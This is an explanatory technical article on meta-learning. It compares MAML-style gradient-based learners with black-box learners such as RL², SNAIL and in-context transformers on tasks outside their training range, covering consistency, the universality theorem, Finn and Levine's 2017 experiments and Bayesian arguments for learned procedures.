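# Gradient-based and black-box meta-learners on tasks outside their training range

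## Two ways to build a system that learns how to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many tasks to become good at learning new ones. An ordinary machine-learning system trains on one task, such as telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and usually needs a lot of data. A meta-learner trains on a family of related problems (cats against dogs, cats against horses and so on) and then has to learn a new one from a few examples. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the idea in a 1987 thesis. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, date its modern revival to the rise of deep learning and sort the systems that followed into two main types.

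Gradient-based meta-learners learn a new task by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Black-box meta-learners, also called memory-based or context-based, keep their weights fixed and adapt only through their internal activity, using a procedure learned in training rather than designed by a person. Researchers disagree about which kind performs better when a new task falls outside the range of the training tasks.

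### A sine curve from five points

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced its method with a small regression problem that suits both designs equally well. Each task is a sine curve, $y = A\sin(x + p)$, with amplitude $A$ between 0.1 and 5 and phase $p$ between 0 and π. The learner receives a few points on the curve, say five, at inputs between −5 and 5, and has to predict the height of the curve at other inputs. Its score is the mean squared error.

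In general, a task pairs a source of data with a measure of success. The data are labelled pictures in image classification, and a history of actions and rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The meta-training distribution is the range of tasks used in training and how often each comes up, given here by the amplitudes and phases above.

Learning then happens in a fast inner loop and a slower outer loop. The inner loop takes five points from a single curve and predicts the rest of it. The outer loop works across many curves to improve the inner loop. After each inner loop, it measures the error on other points from the same curve that were not used for adaptation, and adjusts the system's parameters to reduce that error. *Learning to Learn with Gradients* (Finn, 2018) describes the test error on each task as, in effect, the training error of the meta-learner.

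Training one plain network on all the curves at once would not work. The curves have different heights at any given $x$, and a network with no information about which curve it is predicting minimises its squared error by predicting their average. If amplitudes and phases are drawn uniformly, that average is roughly $1.6\cos x$, which fits hardly any of the tasks. The predictions therefore have to depend on the five points given for each task.

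### MAML: gradient descent from a trained starting point

The method that Finn and colleagues proposed, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), is the standard example of a gradient-based meta-learner. Take an ordinary network $f$ with weights $\theta$, and call the five points $D$. The loss $L(D, \theta)$ is the network's error on those points, and its gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in weight space along which that error rises fastest. MAML takes a step of size $\alpha$ the opposite way and predicts with the new weights:

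$$\hat{y} = f\big(x;\ \theta - \alpha \nabla L(D, \theta)\big)$$

Any network can take a gradient step. From random weights, though, one step on five points achieves very little. The outer loop looks for a starting point from which one step achieves a lot:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{tasks}} L\big(D',\ \theta - \alpha \nabla L(D, \theta)\big)$$

Here $D'$ stands for the fresh points from the same curve. The objective evaluates the weights after the step, but the outer loop adjusts the weights from before the step. The outer loop therefore has to differentiate through the step, taking a gradient of a gradient, which requires extra computation. Finn and colleagues found that leaving out the second derivatives barely reduced accuracy. On a benchmark where photographs are sorted into five classes from one example per class, accuracy went from 48.7% to 48.1%, and the network computation ran about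 a third faster.

For the sine curves, $f$ was a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each. Training used one gradient step of size 0.01 on ten points from each curve. At test time, the same starting weights could be fine-tuned on 5, 10 or 20 points for any number of steps, and predictions kept improving beyond the single step used in training.

The designer of such a system knows beforehand that the inner loop will move the weights downhill on the squared error of the supplied points, for any curve, including those far from anything in training. The shape of the fitted curve after one or two steps is harder to predict, because it depends on $\theta$, which comes from the outer loop.

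### Black-box learners: a network that takes the data as input

A black-box meta-learner replaces the gradient step with more network:

$$\hat{y} = g(D, x;\ \phi) = g\big((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_5, y_5),\ x;\ \phi\big)$$

The five points are now part of the input, alongside the $x$ that needs a prediction. Each training step samples a curve, feeds the network five of its points and a sixth $x$, compares the output with the true height, and adjusts the weights $\phi$. After training, $\phi$ stays fixed. The method for turning five points into a curve is encoded in $\phi$, so there is no loss, gradient or step size at test time.

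One good procedure for fitting sine curves is easy to write by hand. Since $A\sin(x+p)$ equals $a\sin x + b\cos x$, with $a = A\cos p$ and $b = A\sin p$, each curve has only two unknowns, and two points determine both (unless their inputs differ by a multiple of π). A network that learned this procedure would recover a curve of any amplitude. But training might instead produce a procedure that blends curves resembling those seen in training. Both procedures would score well on the training tasks, so the outer loop does little to favour either, and the difference appears only on a curve from outside the training range. Much of the dispute over black-box learners is about which kind of procedure training tends to produce.

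The black-box network can also output the weights of a second network, which then makes the prediction $f(x;\ g(D; \phi))$. The second network's weights change from task to task, while $\phi$ does not.

Three black-box systems come up repeatedly in this debate:

- RL², from Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, is a recurrent network (one that carries a hidden state from each moment to the next) which takes in its past actions and rewards on a reinforcement-learning problem and keeps its hidden state across repeated attempts at the same problem.
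- SNAIL, from Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, takes in a sequence of labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one, and combines convolutions, which pool information over stretches of the sequence, with attention, which picks out single items from it.
- Transformers learning in context, the networks behind today's language models, adapt to examples placed in their input with no change to their weights.

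Transformers complicate the division between gradient-based and black-box meta-learners. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) compares a single simplified attention layer, trained on linear regression tasks, with one step of ordinary gradient descent. The two made nearly identical predictions. On sine curves, a small transformer performed about as well as a meta-learned network whose output layer took one gradient step. So a learned inner loop can turn out to be gradient descent, at least on small problems like these. The families still differ in that MAML's designer built gradient descent into the inner loop, while researchers had to train the transformer and examine it to find gradient descent there.

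The same experiments show that hand-written gradient descent also depends on the training range. When the researchers rescaled the inputs or the target functions away from their training values, the attention layer and the gradient step got worse together. The researchers had tuned the step size for inputs between −1 and 1. Larger inputs make the error surface steeper, so a step of the same size can overshoot.

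### How much of the inner loop the designer writes

| System | What the designer fixes | What the outer loop learns | What changes during a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | The loss, the gradient rule, usually the step size | The starting weights | The weights |
| RL² | The recurrent architecture, its inputs, when its memory resets | All the network's weights | The hidden state |
| SNAIL | The arrangement of convolutions and attention | All the network's weights | Internal activity |
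| Transformer learning in context | The layers and the format of the input | All the network's weights | Internal activity |

Many systems fall between these rows. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) arranges methods by how much structure the designer builds into the inner loop, with MAML near one end and black-box networks near the other. The outer loop learns whatever the designer leaves open. Starting from MAML, a designer can first let the outer loop learn the step size, then perhaps a matrix $M$ that stretches and rotates the gradient before the step, which turns the update into $\theta - \alpha M \nabla L$. The outer loop can also learn the loss. Further along are learned optimizers, which are networks that take in gradients and output weight changes. At the far end, the designer writes no update rule.

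Even with a black-box learner, the designer makes some choices. Duan and colleagues preserve RL²'s hidden state between attempts at one problem and reset it between problems, which marks the boundary between tasks for the network. Some designs feed a black-box learner only averages over the data points, so the order of the points makes no difference. This indifference to order is an inductive bias (an assumption in place before any data arrive), and it holds equally on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

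In principle, MAML can learn as much as a black-box network. Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that a deep enough network taking a single gradient step can approximate any learning procedure that ignores the order of its examples, given a standard loss such as squared error. The proof shows that suitable starting weights exist, but not that the outer loop will find them. Even so, it means that the two designs differ less in what they can represent than in how they behave on tasks outside their training range. Beck and colleagues judge that methods with more hand-written structure generalise better to novel tasks, while methods with less specialise better to the training distribution. They add that this describes current methods and may not hold in general.

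### New tasks inside the range and outside it

The outer loop almost certainly never drew a curve with exactly amplitude 3.2 and phase 1, but it did draw curves with values on either side, so a learner can do well on this one by interpolating. A curve with amplitude 8 is different because its amplitude is larger than any the outer loop drew, which leaves training curves on only one side of it. Facing a task like this, outside the meta-training distribution, is called task extrapolation.

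A task can lie outside the training range even when its amplitude does not. Adding π to the phase of a sine curve turns it upside down, so the curves with phases between π and 2π are mirror images of the training curves, with the same amplitudes, but none of them appeared in training. Every training curve is at or above zero at $x = 0$, while these mirror images are all below it. A black-box learner could absorb that regularity into its procedure without anyone noticing, because it always holds on the training range.

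Predicting a familiar curve at $x = 7$, when all the training inputs lay between −5 and 5, is a different problem again, because only the query is outside the training range.

The best-known meta-learning benchmarks test new tasks from inside the training range. Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, is typical. Finn and colleagues picked 1,200 characters at random for training, regardless of alphabet, and tested on the rest. The test characters are new, but they are similar in kind to the training characters and often come from the same alphabets. A high score is therefore good evidence of fast learning but weak evidence of extrapolation. With photographs or text, it is also much harder to tell how far outside the range a task lies, because there is no numerical parameter, such as amplitude, to measure it by.

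### Bad first guesses and errors that never shrink

Any learner will do worse on sufficiently strange tasks. Whether it fails gracefully depends on the measure. If $E_n$ is the error after $n$ data points from the new task, one measure is how large $E_n$ is for small $n$, and the other is whether $E_n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

The learner with the lower error after a few data points may not have the lower error after many. Suppose a learner trained on sine curves with amplitudes up to 5 never outputs a height above 5, and is then tested on a curve of amplitude 8. If it gets the phase right and predicts a sine curve of amplitude 5, its mean squared error over a full cycle is 4.5. Predicting a flat line at zero would give an error of 32, so this is quite a good first guess. But after a thousand more points, the error is still 4.5. Another learner's error might start at 20 and fall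 steadily to zero. The better learner depends on the adaptation budget, meaning how much data or how many steps the new task allows.

Beck and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an imaginary robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. A gradient-based robot may touch a hot stove several times before it estimates the gradient well enough to stop, while a black-box robot may never touch a hot surface more than once. But if no stove appeared in training, the black-box robot is unlikely ever to learn to cook on one, whereas the gradient-based robot could, with enough data.

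Even inside the training range, the ranking of methods can change with the number of episodes allowed, so an experiment that reports only one budget can favour either side. Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms on randomly generated decision problems from RL²'s training distribution. Over ten episodes, RL² collected an average reward of 156, against 150 for the best competitor. Over 100 episodes, it collected 1,914, against 1,974 for the best competitor. They suspected that RL² fell behind because the outer loop's learning problem gets harder as trials lengthen, not because of a limit on what the network could represent.

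A gradient-based learner can use more data or take more steps on the data it has. A black-box learner of the kind described here can only use more data, and adding it may take the input outside the training range. Mishra and colleagues trained SNAIL for image classification on one to five examples per class. Fifty examples per class would make an input far longer than any in training, even if the task itself were ordinary. This matters for the second measure because its ideal form, which Finn calls consistency, requires a learner to reach the right answer on any task given unlimited data.

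### Three positions

Finn and Levine argue that gradient descent in the inner loop produces learning strategies that generalise more widely beyond the training tasks than those of recurrent networks. Mishra and colleagues argue that building in gradient descent rules out better strategies that exploit the structure of a domain, and that a generic network should learn the whole algorithm from data. A third position is that whether the weights keep changing during the new task matters more than where the update rule comes from, since a learner with frozen weights can only carry out a procedure fixed during training.

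## The case for keeping gradient descent in the inner loop

Finn and Levine want a meta-learner that keeps improving as it gets more data from a new task, even when the task is unlike anything in training. Ordinary gradient descent usually does this, so they keep it in the inner loop and use the outer loop only to set its starting point. In a 2017 talk, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn describes the aim as an algorithm that interpolates. It should need only a few examples for a task from the training distribution, and fall back on learning from scratch, which takes far more data, for a task that has nothing in common with training. A related but unfamiliar task should need an amount of data in between.

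### Consistency

In the 2018 thesis, Finn gives consistency a formal definition that captures this aim. Write $f(D, x)$ for a learner's prediction at input $x$ after it has learned from the dataset $D$, and $y$ for the true output. The learner is consistent if

$$\lim_{|D| \to \infty} f(D, x) = y \quad \text{for every } x$$

This formula includes neither the meta-training distribution nor how fast the learner learns, so a learner that needs a million points from a task unlike those in meta-training still qualifies. The only precondition is that the learner can represent the true function.

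Whether gradient descent meets the definition of consistency depends on the problem. Finn counts it as consistent on convex problems with cleanly separable data, apart from numerical trouble. A convex error surface is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill from any point leads to the bottom. A neural network's error surface can have many dips, and Finn relies on experience rather than proof that large enough networks with enough data reach low training error. The thesis then adopts the convention that learned procedures should be consistent "insofar as gradient descent is consistent". MAML meets that standard if it takes enough steps, because on a new task it only runs gradient descent from an unusual starting point.

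The experience that Finn cites is weaker support than it may seem, because it is about training error, and a network can fit its training points perfectly and still be wrong everywhere else. In *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, Drews and Kohler (2022) cite an earlier proof that estimates that fit every training point exactly do not, in general, converge to the true function as the sample grows.

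Drews and Kohler also prove a positive result that did not exist when Finn wrote, which is that a deep network trained by gradient descent can be universally consistent. This means that its expected squared error shrinks to zero for any data whose outputs have finite variance. Their network consists of many small networks side by side, has far more weights than there are data points, and grows with the sample. The hidden weights start at random within set bounds, the output weights start at zero, the steps are tiny, and the descent stops fairly soon. Under these conditions the hidden weights barely move, so gradient descent mostly learns how to combine the features from the random start. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing". *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) gives a similar theorem for bounded inputs, without the penalty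 on large output weights that Drews and Kohler added to the loss.

Consistency has now been proved for some non-convex problems as well as convex ones, but neither proof covers MAML, whose consistency still rests on the convention. MAML's network has a fixed size, and its starting weights come from other tasks rather than a random draw. Weights that suit the training tasks might hold back gradient descent on a very different one.

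A black-box learner's weights are frozen, so how it handles a large dataset from an unfamiliar task depends entirely on the procedure it learned in training. Finn writes that even with an extremely large dataset, "one can only hope for good extrapolation performance". Black-box learners may still succeed, but their success is not guaranteed. For example, a network that had learned to solve each sine curve for its two unknowns would be consistent, but nothing in the design makes training produce that procedure.

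Finn also expects, based on the definition, that a consistent learner should not do much worse than learning from scratch when its starting point is not completely wrong for a new task, and should probably do better if that starting point is in roughly the right direction. This is a reasonable guess about finite data, but the definition doesn't entail it, because a limit puts no bound on the error at any particular sample size.

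### Estimating a mean from five observations

A problem simple enough to solve by hand shows where the two designs differ. In each task, the learner has to estimate a hidden number $\mu$ from five observations, each equal to $\mu$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The average of the observations is $\bar{x}$. In training, $\mu$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is $\frac{5}{6}\bar{x}$. It shrinks the average towards zero because the training means cluster there, and the shrinkage has the same effect as adding a sixth observation equal to zero.

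A black-box network that reads the five numbers and is trained to low error will compute $\frac{5}{6}\bar{x}$, or something very close to it, on the inputs it sees in training. A gradient-based learner can compute the same estimate. If the loss is half the average squared distance between the estimate $\theta$ and the observations, its gradient is $\theta - \bar{x}$, so one step of size $\alpha$ from $\theta = 0$ gives $\alpha\bar{x}$. An outer loop that tunes the start and the step size will settle on a start of 0 and a step size of 5/6. The two learners then compute the same function, so no test on the training distribution could tell them apart.

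Now give both of them a task where the five observations average 10, far outside anything in training. Both return 8.33. (This assumes that the network extends its rule in a straight line. A real network might do something odder with inputs that large.) At this point the black-box learner has finished. The gradient-based learner can take another step on the same five observations, which closes five-sixths of the remaining gap and brings it to 9.72. A third step brings it to 9.95. After $k$ steps the estimate is

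$$\theta_k = \bar{x}\left(1 - \frac{1}{6^k}\right)$$

The extra steps increase the expected error on the training distribution, because they undo shrinkage that was useful there. Running the descent to convergence gives $\bar{x}$ itself, whose expected squared error is 0.200, compared with 0.167 for the single step.

| Steps | Estimate when the observations average 10 | Expected squared error on training tasks | Variance of the matching prior |
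|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.33 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 0.190 | 7 |
| 3 | 9.95 | 0.198 | 43 |
| No limit | 10 | 0.200 | Unbounded |

The last column shows the same trade-off in Bayesian terms. Finn notes that stopping gradient descent after a fixed number of steps amounts to choosing the most probable answer under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point. This is exact in linear problems like this one and approximate in deep networks. One step of size 5/6 corresponds to a prior of variance 1, which is the true training distribution. Two steps correspond to a prior of variance 7, as if the training means had been much more spread out. The number of steps therefore controls how much the learner relies on its training, and a designer can change that number after training.

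If the true mean is 10, the single step has an expected squared error of about 2.9, while full descent still has 0.2. Full descent does better on any task whose true mean is more than about 1.5 from zero, which includes roughly one training task in seven. The single step's 5/6 rule still has lower error on average over the training distribution.

The example favors gradient descent in one respect, because an average of 10 is obviously unusual and anyone would know to take more gradient steps. With photographs or robot controls, a designer may not be able to tell an unusual task from an ordinary one, so may not know how many steps to allow.

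A gradient step alone does not make the learner consistent. Given five million observations that average 10, the one-step learner still returns 8.33. It becomes consistent only if it keeps taking steps, and a MAML learner limited to the number of steps it used in training is no more consistent than the black-box network.

### More data for a procedure that trained on little

Exact Bayesian updating would avoid this problem without any gradient steps. With $n$ observations, the best estimate under the training distribution is $\frac{n}{n+1}\bar{x}$. If the observations average 10, the estimate is 8.33 after five observations, 9.80 after fifty and 9.98 after five hundred. The prior always has the weight of a single observation at zero, so its influence shrinks as data accumulate, and the estimate converges even if the prior is badly wrong about the task.

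A network that always sees five observations in training can use the constant 5/6 instead of the general rule $\frac{n}{n+1}$. The two score identically on every training task and differ only when the number of observations changes. Training on datasets of several sizes would push the network towards the general rule over those sizes, but its behaviour beyond them would still not be guaranteed.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that something very like this happens in a simplified transformer. Their learner is one attention layer with the usual nonlinearity (the softmax) removed, and each task is a linear function, $y = wx$ in the case of a single input. The layer trains on prompts of $N$ example pairs and then receives $M$ pairs from a new task. Zhang and colleagues worked out exactly which procedure training converges to.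 For one input of variance 1, it predicts

$$\hat{y} = x \cdot \frac{N}{N+2} \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} x_i y_i$$

As $M$ grows, the average on the right approaches the true slope $w$, and the prediction approaches $\frac{N}{N+2}$ of the correct value. A layer trained on five pairs therefore approaches 5/7 of the correct value, and one trained on fifty approaches 96%, however many test pairs they get. The remaining squared error shrinks roughly as $1/N^2$ with the training length $N$, but it stays above zero for any finite $N$.

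The formula is also one step of gradient descent on squared error, starting from a slope of zero, with step size $\frac{N}{N+2}$. So this black-box learner has learned to take a gradient step, but like the one-step learner of means, it is still inconsistent because it takes only one. Its weights fix the number of steps, whereas Finn and Levine's design allows more steps.

Larger transformers show a milder version of the problem. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on prompts of 50 examples and tested them on prompts of up to 100. Each task was a noisy curve built from sine and cosine waves of up to ten frequencies, and the prompts did not specify how many. The paper compared the transformers with exact Bayesian averaging over all the possible numbers of frequencies, which no predictor can beat on these tasks.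 The transformers needed about as many examples as the Bayesian predictor to reach a modest accuracy, but often 1.5 times as many to reach a high one. Joo and Klabjan take this as evidence that in-context learning may lack consistency, and they support it with an information-theoretic argument that scaling up models and data is unlikely to remove the shortfall.

This result gives only limited support for keeping gradient descent in the inner loop, for two reasons. The transformers' errors generally kept falling with more examples, although too slowly. The test curves also came from the training distribution, so the experiment tested extrapolation to more data rather than to different kinds of tasks.

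*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) helps to explain why errors might fall and then stall. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers trained on simulated datasets to imitate Bayesian prediction. Under suitable conditions, exact Bayesian prediction converges to the best approximation its prior allows, even when the truth lies outside the prior. This result does not carry over to a network that learned to imitate Bayesian prediction only at limited sample sizes. Nagler splits the network's error into variance and bias. Variance is the scatter in predictions from one random sample to another, and it vanishes if each example's influence shrinks as the dataset grows. Bias is the error left after averaging across samples, and it can vanish only if the prediction relies on examples close to the query. The transformer design ensures that the variance vanishes,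 but not the bias. Similarly, more data remove the 5/6 rule's scatter but not its pull towards zero.

The same work includes a partial counterexample. TabPFN, a network of this type for tabular data, was trained on at most 1,023 examples at a time but kept improving when given more. Nagler says that whether a network does this depends on its structure in a way that is not obvious. This fits Finn's wording fairly well, since TabPFN improved as hoped, but nothing guaranteed beforehand that it would.

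### What one gradient step can represent

Finn and Levine use their universality theorem to answer the objection that a hand-written update rule must limit what a meta-learner can do. The objection arises because a black-box learner can in principle carry out any procedure, while MAML can only run gradient descent from a learned initialization.

"Meta-Learning and Universality" treats a learning procedure as a function that takes a dataset and a query $x^*$ and returns a prediction. By standard results on neural networks, a large enough recurrent network that reads the dataset and the query can approximate any such function. This is much less clear for MAML, because the labels can influence the prediction only through the gradient. The paper proves that, from suitable starting weights, one gradient step in a deep network can still approximate any continuous function of the dataset and the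 query over a bounded range, as long as the order of the examples does not matter. If the labels are continuous, no two examples may share the same input. The proof also assumes a step size small enough that terms in its square can be ignored.

Depth matters because one gradient step changes a weight matrix in a very restricted way. Suppose the dataset is a single example. On the forward pass, a layer with weight matrix $W$ receives a vector of activations $b$. On the backward pass, it receives an error signal $a$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is the outer product $ab^{\top}$, a matrix of rank one whose entry in row $r$ and column $s$ is $a_r b_s$. When the query arrives with activations $b^*$, the step has changed the layer's output by

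$$-\alpha\, a\, (b \cdot b^*)$$

This change always points along $a$. The query affects only its size, through a single number that measures how similar the query is to the example. One matrix can't express much of a learning procedure this way. But if $N$ matrices are multiplied in sequence with no nonlinearity between them, each contributes its own rank-one change, and their product can change by rank $N$. In the proof, these layers are constructed so that their activations are never negative. An ordinary network's nonlinearities therefore don't change the activations, and the layers act as a product of matrices.

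Finn and Levine then divide the layers into channels. One channel carries features of the example's input forward. Another holds only zeros on the forward pass, but the error signal travels back through it and brings the label along. The gradient multiplies the backward signal by the forward activations, so the step writes new connections from the input channel into the label channel. When the query comes through afterwards, its features cross those connections, and the label channel fills with

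$$z^* = -\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, e(y)\, k_i(x, x^*)$$

where $e(y)$ is the label as the gradient delivers it, $k_i$ compares the example's input with the query, and the matrix $A_i$ decides where layer $i$ puts its contribution. The designer of the proof gets to choose $k_i$ and $A_i$ by choosing the starting weights.

A lookup table completes the proof. It divides the range of inputs into bins and assigns one layer to each pair of bins. For each pair, $k_i$ is 1 when the example falls in the first bin and the query in the second, and 0 otherwise, while $A_i$ writes the label into a slot reserved for that pair. After the step, $z^*$ is a list of zeros with the label in one slot, and the slot's position identifies both the example's input and the query to within the width of a bin. A further network can then read the list and compute any function of it. With several examples, the step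 averages their gradients, so the list holds several labels but doesn't record the order in which they came.

Two smaller devices make the construction work. First, the network's output stage sends the label back before the gradient step and computes an answer after it, switching based on whether the label channel is still zero. Second, the network has an extra input parameter that starts at zero and becomes nonzero after the step. Without this parameter, the network would have to process the example and the query in the same way and could not represent some functions of the two.

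The label must be recoverable from the gradient of the loss, because it enters the update only through that gradient, and some losses don't meet this requirement. Before the step, the construction predicts zero. With squared error, the gradient at that point is $-y$, which determines the label exactly. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and five classes, the gradient is −0.8 for the correct class and 0.2 for each of the others, which identifies the class. (Finn and Levine describe this map from label to gradient as invertible. It isn't invertible for arbitrary vectors, because it sends any vector of equal entries to zero, but it does give different classes different gradients.) With absolute error, labels of 3 and 300 both give a gradient of −1, so the gradient can't distinguish them. The hinge loss, which penalises a classifier for falling short of a set margin, also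 has a gradient that is constant over long stretches, as does the Huber loss wherever errors are large. A learned optimizer that receives gradients but not labels would lose the same information.

The theorem answers the objection about what MAML can represent, but the network it constructs is impractically large. With 100 bins for the example and 100 for the query, the table needs about 10,000 layers. Finn and Levine call this part of the proof simple but inefficient. They expect a much simpler network to suffice when the gradient points towards improvement, since the construction works even when the gradient points the wrong way.

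Finn and Levine also looked for evidence of the theorem in practice, using cubic polynomial tasks with 40 example points each. The networks had between one and five hidden layers and about 40,000 weights. MAML did better with more depth. An ordinary network that received the polynomial's coefficients as input did not improve beyond one hidden layer, so the polynomials themselves did not require the extra depth. The comparison is a little uneven for the shallowest networks, because a single-layer network with the full number of weights trained badly and Finn and Levine replaced it with a much smaller one of 250 units.

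The theorem does not by itself favour MAML on unfamiliar tasks. If MAML can encode any learning procedure in some starting point, it can also encode one that extrapolates terribly, which matters for predictability as well. Whether MAML extrapolates better depends on the procedures that training actually finds, and this has to be tested by experiment.

### The experiments of 2017

Finn and Levine compared MAML with SNAIL, which uses convolutions and attention, and MetaNet, a memory-based network that Munkhdalai and Yu had published earlier that year. Both were among the strongest black-box learners of the time.

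The first set of tasks used the same family of sine curves and the same training range as before, with five points from each curve. The tests moved to amplitudes between 5 and 10, and to the upside-down curves with phases between π and 2π. The second set used Omniglot, with five characters to tell apart and one example of each. Training used ordinary characters, and the tests sheared or scaled them by increasing amounts.

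The three methods did about equally well inside the training range, so better training alone does not explain the differences outside it. Outside the range, MAML did better on both sets of tasks. Finn and Levine describe a clear trend of black-box learners acquiring strategies that generalise less widely.

They also tested what happens when MAML takes more gradient steps than it was trained for. On sine curves, a starting point trained for five steps kept improving after the fifth, especially on curves from outside the training range, as we would expect from the example of the mean. On Omniglot, with twenty characters and one example of each, a starting point trained for five steps could take 100 without losing test accuracy. A network with random starting weights also reached perfect accuracy on the twenty examples, but it did badly on new images of the same characters.

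In the example of the mean, extra steps reduced accuracy on familiar tasks because the observations were noisy. If the noise variance were 0.01 instead of 1, full descent would have an expected squared error of 0.002, and the best possible estimate would be better by less than 1%. The Omniglot result was different, but its labels are clean, so there was little noise to fit. A network can also overfit without noise, as the random start shows, because a few examples leave most of its weights undetermined. The trained start must have supplied the missing structure. The sine curves are more direct evidence of this. Finn found that MAML could be given points from only one half of the input range and still draw the other half of the curve correctly, so the starting weights had captured the fact that the curves repeat.

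These results depended on training the initial weights for adaptation as well as on gradient descent. Finn and Levine also trained a network that received a description of each task as input, then fine-tuned it on new curves by gradient descent. It overfitted easily on curves outside the training range.

It is unclear how much these results tell us today, because the networks were tiny and the shifts were modest. For sine curves, MAML had two hidden layers of 100 units, and SNAIL had eight narrow convolutions and two attention blocks. The Omniglot images measured 28 by 28 pixels. The shifted amplitudes were no more than twice the largest in training. Finn and Levine published the out-of-range results as curves with confidence intervals, averaged over 1,200 trials for MAML and SNAIL and 600 for MetaNet. Readers can see which method did better but cannot measure the gap precisely.

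Finn and Levine were also testing a method that Finn had helped to invent, though they took some care to make the comparison fair. On Omniglot they ran each competitor with its original code and default settings, and all the methods used the same design for processing images. But default settings are usually the ones that do well on standard benchmarks, which test new tasks from inside the training range. Someone who wanted SNAIL to extrapolate might have configured or trained it differently.

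The experiments also provide little evidence about consistency, which the argument depends on. Every test measured error after only five examples, or one per class, and varied only how far the task had shifted from the training range or how many steps MAML took. None tested whether, given thousands of examples of an unfamiliar task, a black-box learner's error would stop falling while MAML's fell towards zero.

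The comparison between MAML and SNAIL changed two things at once. MAML had gradient descent in its inner loop, and it was also the only one of the two whose weights were updated on the new task at test time. SNAIL's poorer results could therefore reflect either the procedure it had learned or just its frozen weights. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) later tested this distinction in reinforcement learning.

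## The case for learning the whole algorithm from data

For tasks from the training distribution, theory supports Mishra and colleagues' objection to a hand-written inner loop. A network trained to predict well across many tasks approaches the best possible learner for those tasks if it is large enough and training succeeds. Defenders of black-box learners also argue that gradient steps waste scarce data, and that enough variety in training can produce a procedure that works outside the training range.

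### Why predicting across tasks produces a Bayesian learner

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives the theoretical result for networks that predict a sequence one item at a time. In the simplest case, each task is a coin with its own probability $\theta$ of landing heads. Training draws a coin from a prior distribution $P(\theta)$ and flips it repeatedly. Before each flip, the network predicts the probability $q$ of heads from the earlier flips, without access to $\theta$. Its loss is $-\log q$ if the coin lands heads and $-\log(1-q)$ if it lands tails.

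Take one history $h$, such as three heads and a tail, and consider all the training sequences that begin with it. The network has to give the same $q$ for all of them, because $h$ is all it has seen. If a fraction $p$ of these sequences continue with heads, the average loss at this point is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q=p$.

The value of $p$ depends on which coins produced these sequences. A coin's share of them is proportional to how often training draws that coin, $P(\theta)$, times how often the coin produces this history, $P(h\mid\theta)$. Scaled to add up to one, these products are the probabilities that Bayes's rule assigns to each coin after seeing $h$. So the best prediction is

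$$p=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,\theta$$

A statistician who knew the prior and updated on every flip would make the same prediction. If all biases are equally likely, that prediction is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so three heads in four flips gives 2/3. Bayes's rule doesn't have to be programmed into the network, because the way training samples its data already follows the rule. With squared error instead of log loss, the same reasoning shows that the best prediction is the average of the unknown quantity under the updated probabilities. This is why the black-box network in the earlier example of the mean settles on $\frac{5}{6}\bar{x}$.

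Training a network to approximate Bayesian inference is usually called amortised Bayesian inference, a term that *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) also uses. The heavy computation happens during training, so a new task needs only a pass through the network. This is useful because exact Bayesian updating is intractable for most interesting families of tasks. Someone who can simulate the tasks but can't compute the integrals can still train a network to approximate the Bayesian answer.

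Trained networks come close to this ideal on simple problems. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on sequences of ten coin flips. Its memory states formed almost the same grid as the counts of heads and tails an exact predictor would keep. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues then tested LSTMs on ten prediction problems and four bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The bandits are a harder test because good play requires trying the less familiar machine at the right times. Over episodes of 20 steps, the trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact Bayesian solutions.

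Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the two kinds of agent. They could translate the LSTM's states into the exact agent's states with almost no change in output. Translating in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the LSTM stores some distinctions that don't matter. For example, the LSTM might be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which put the exact agent in the same state.

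These experiments used problems with known exact solutions and drew the test tasks from the training distribution. Mikulik and colleagues note that on harder problems the network may be unable to represent the best solution, or training may not find it.

The Bayesian argument applies to MAML as well as to black-box learners. By Finn and Levine's theorem, a deep enough MAML network could represent the Bayesian predictor, so in principle both have the same optimum. A black-box learner can reach it without the impractical depth that MAML would need.

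### Tasks that training never samples

The average loss over all of training is a sum over histories:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_h P(h)\times(\text{average loss after } h)$$

If no training task can produce a history, its $P(h)$ is zero, and the network's output after that history has no effect on the loss. Two networks that give the same outputs after every possible training history therefore have the same loss, however much their outputs differ after other histories.

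In the sine curve example, no curve in the training range passes through all five points from a curve of amplitude 8. Bayes's rule then requires dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. The network will still output something, but we can't use the Bayesian argument to predict what.

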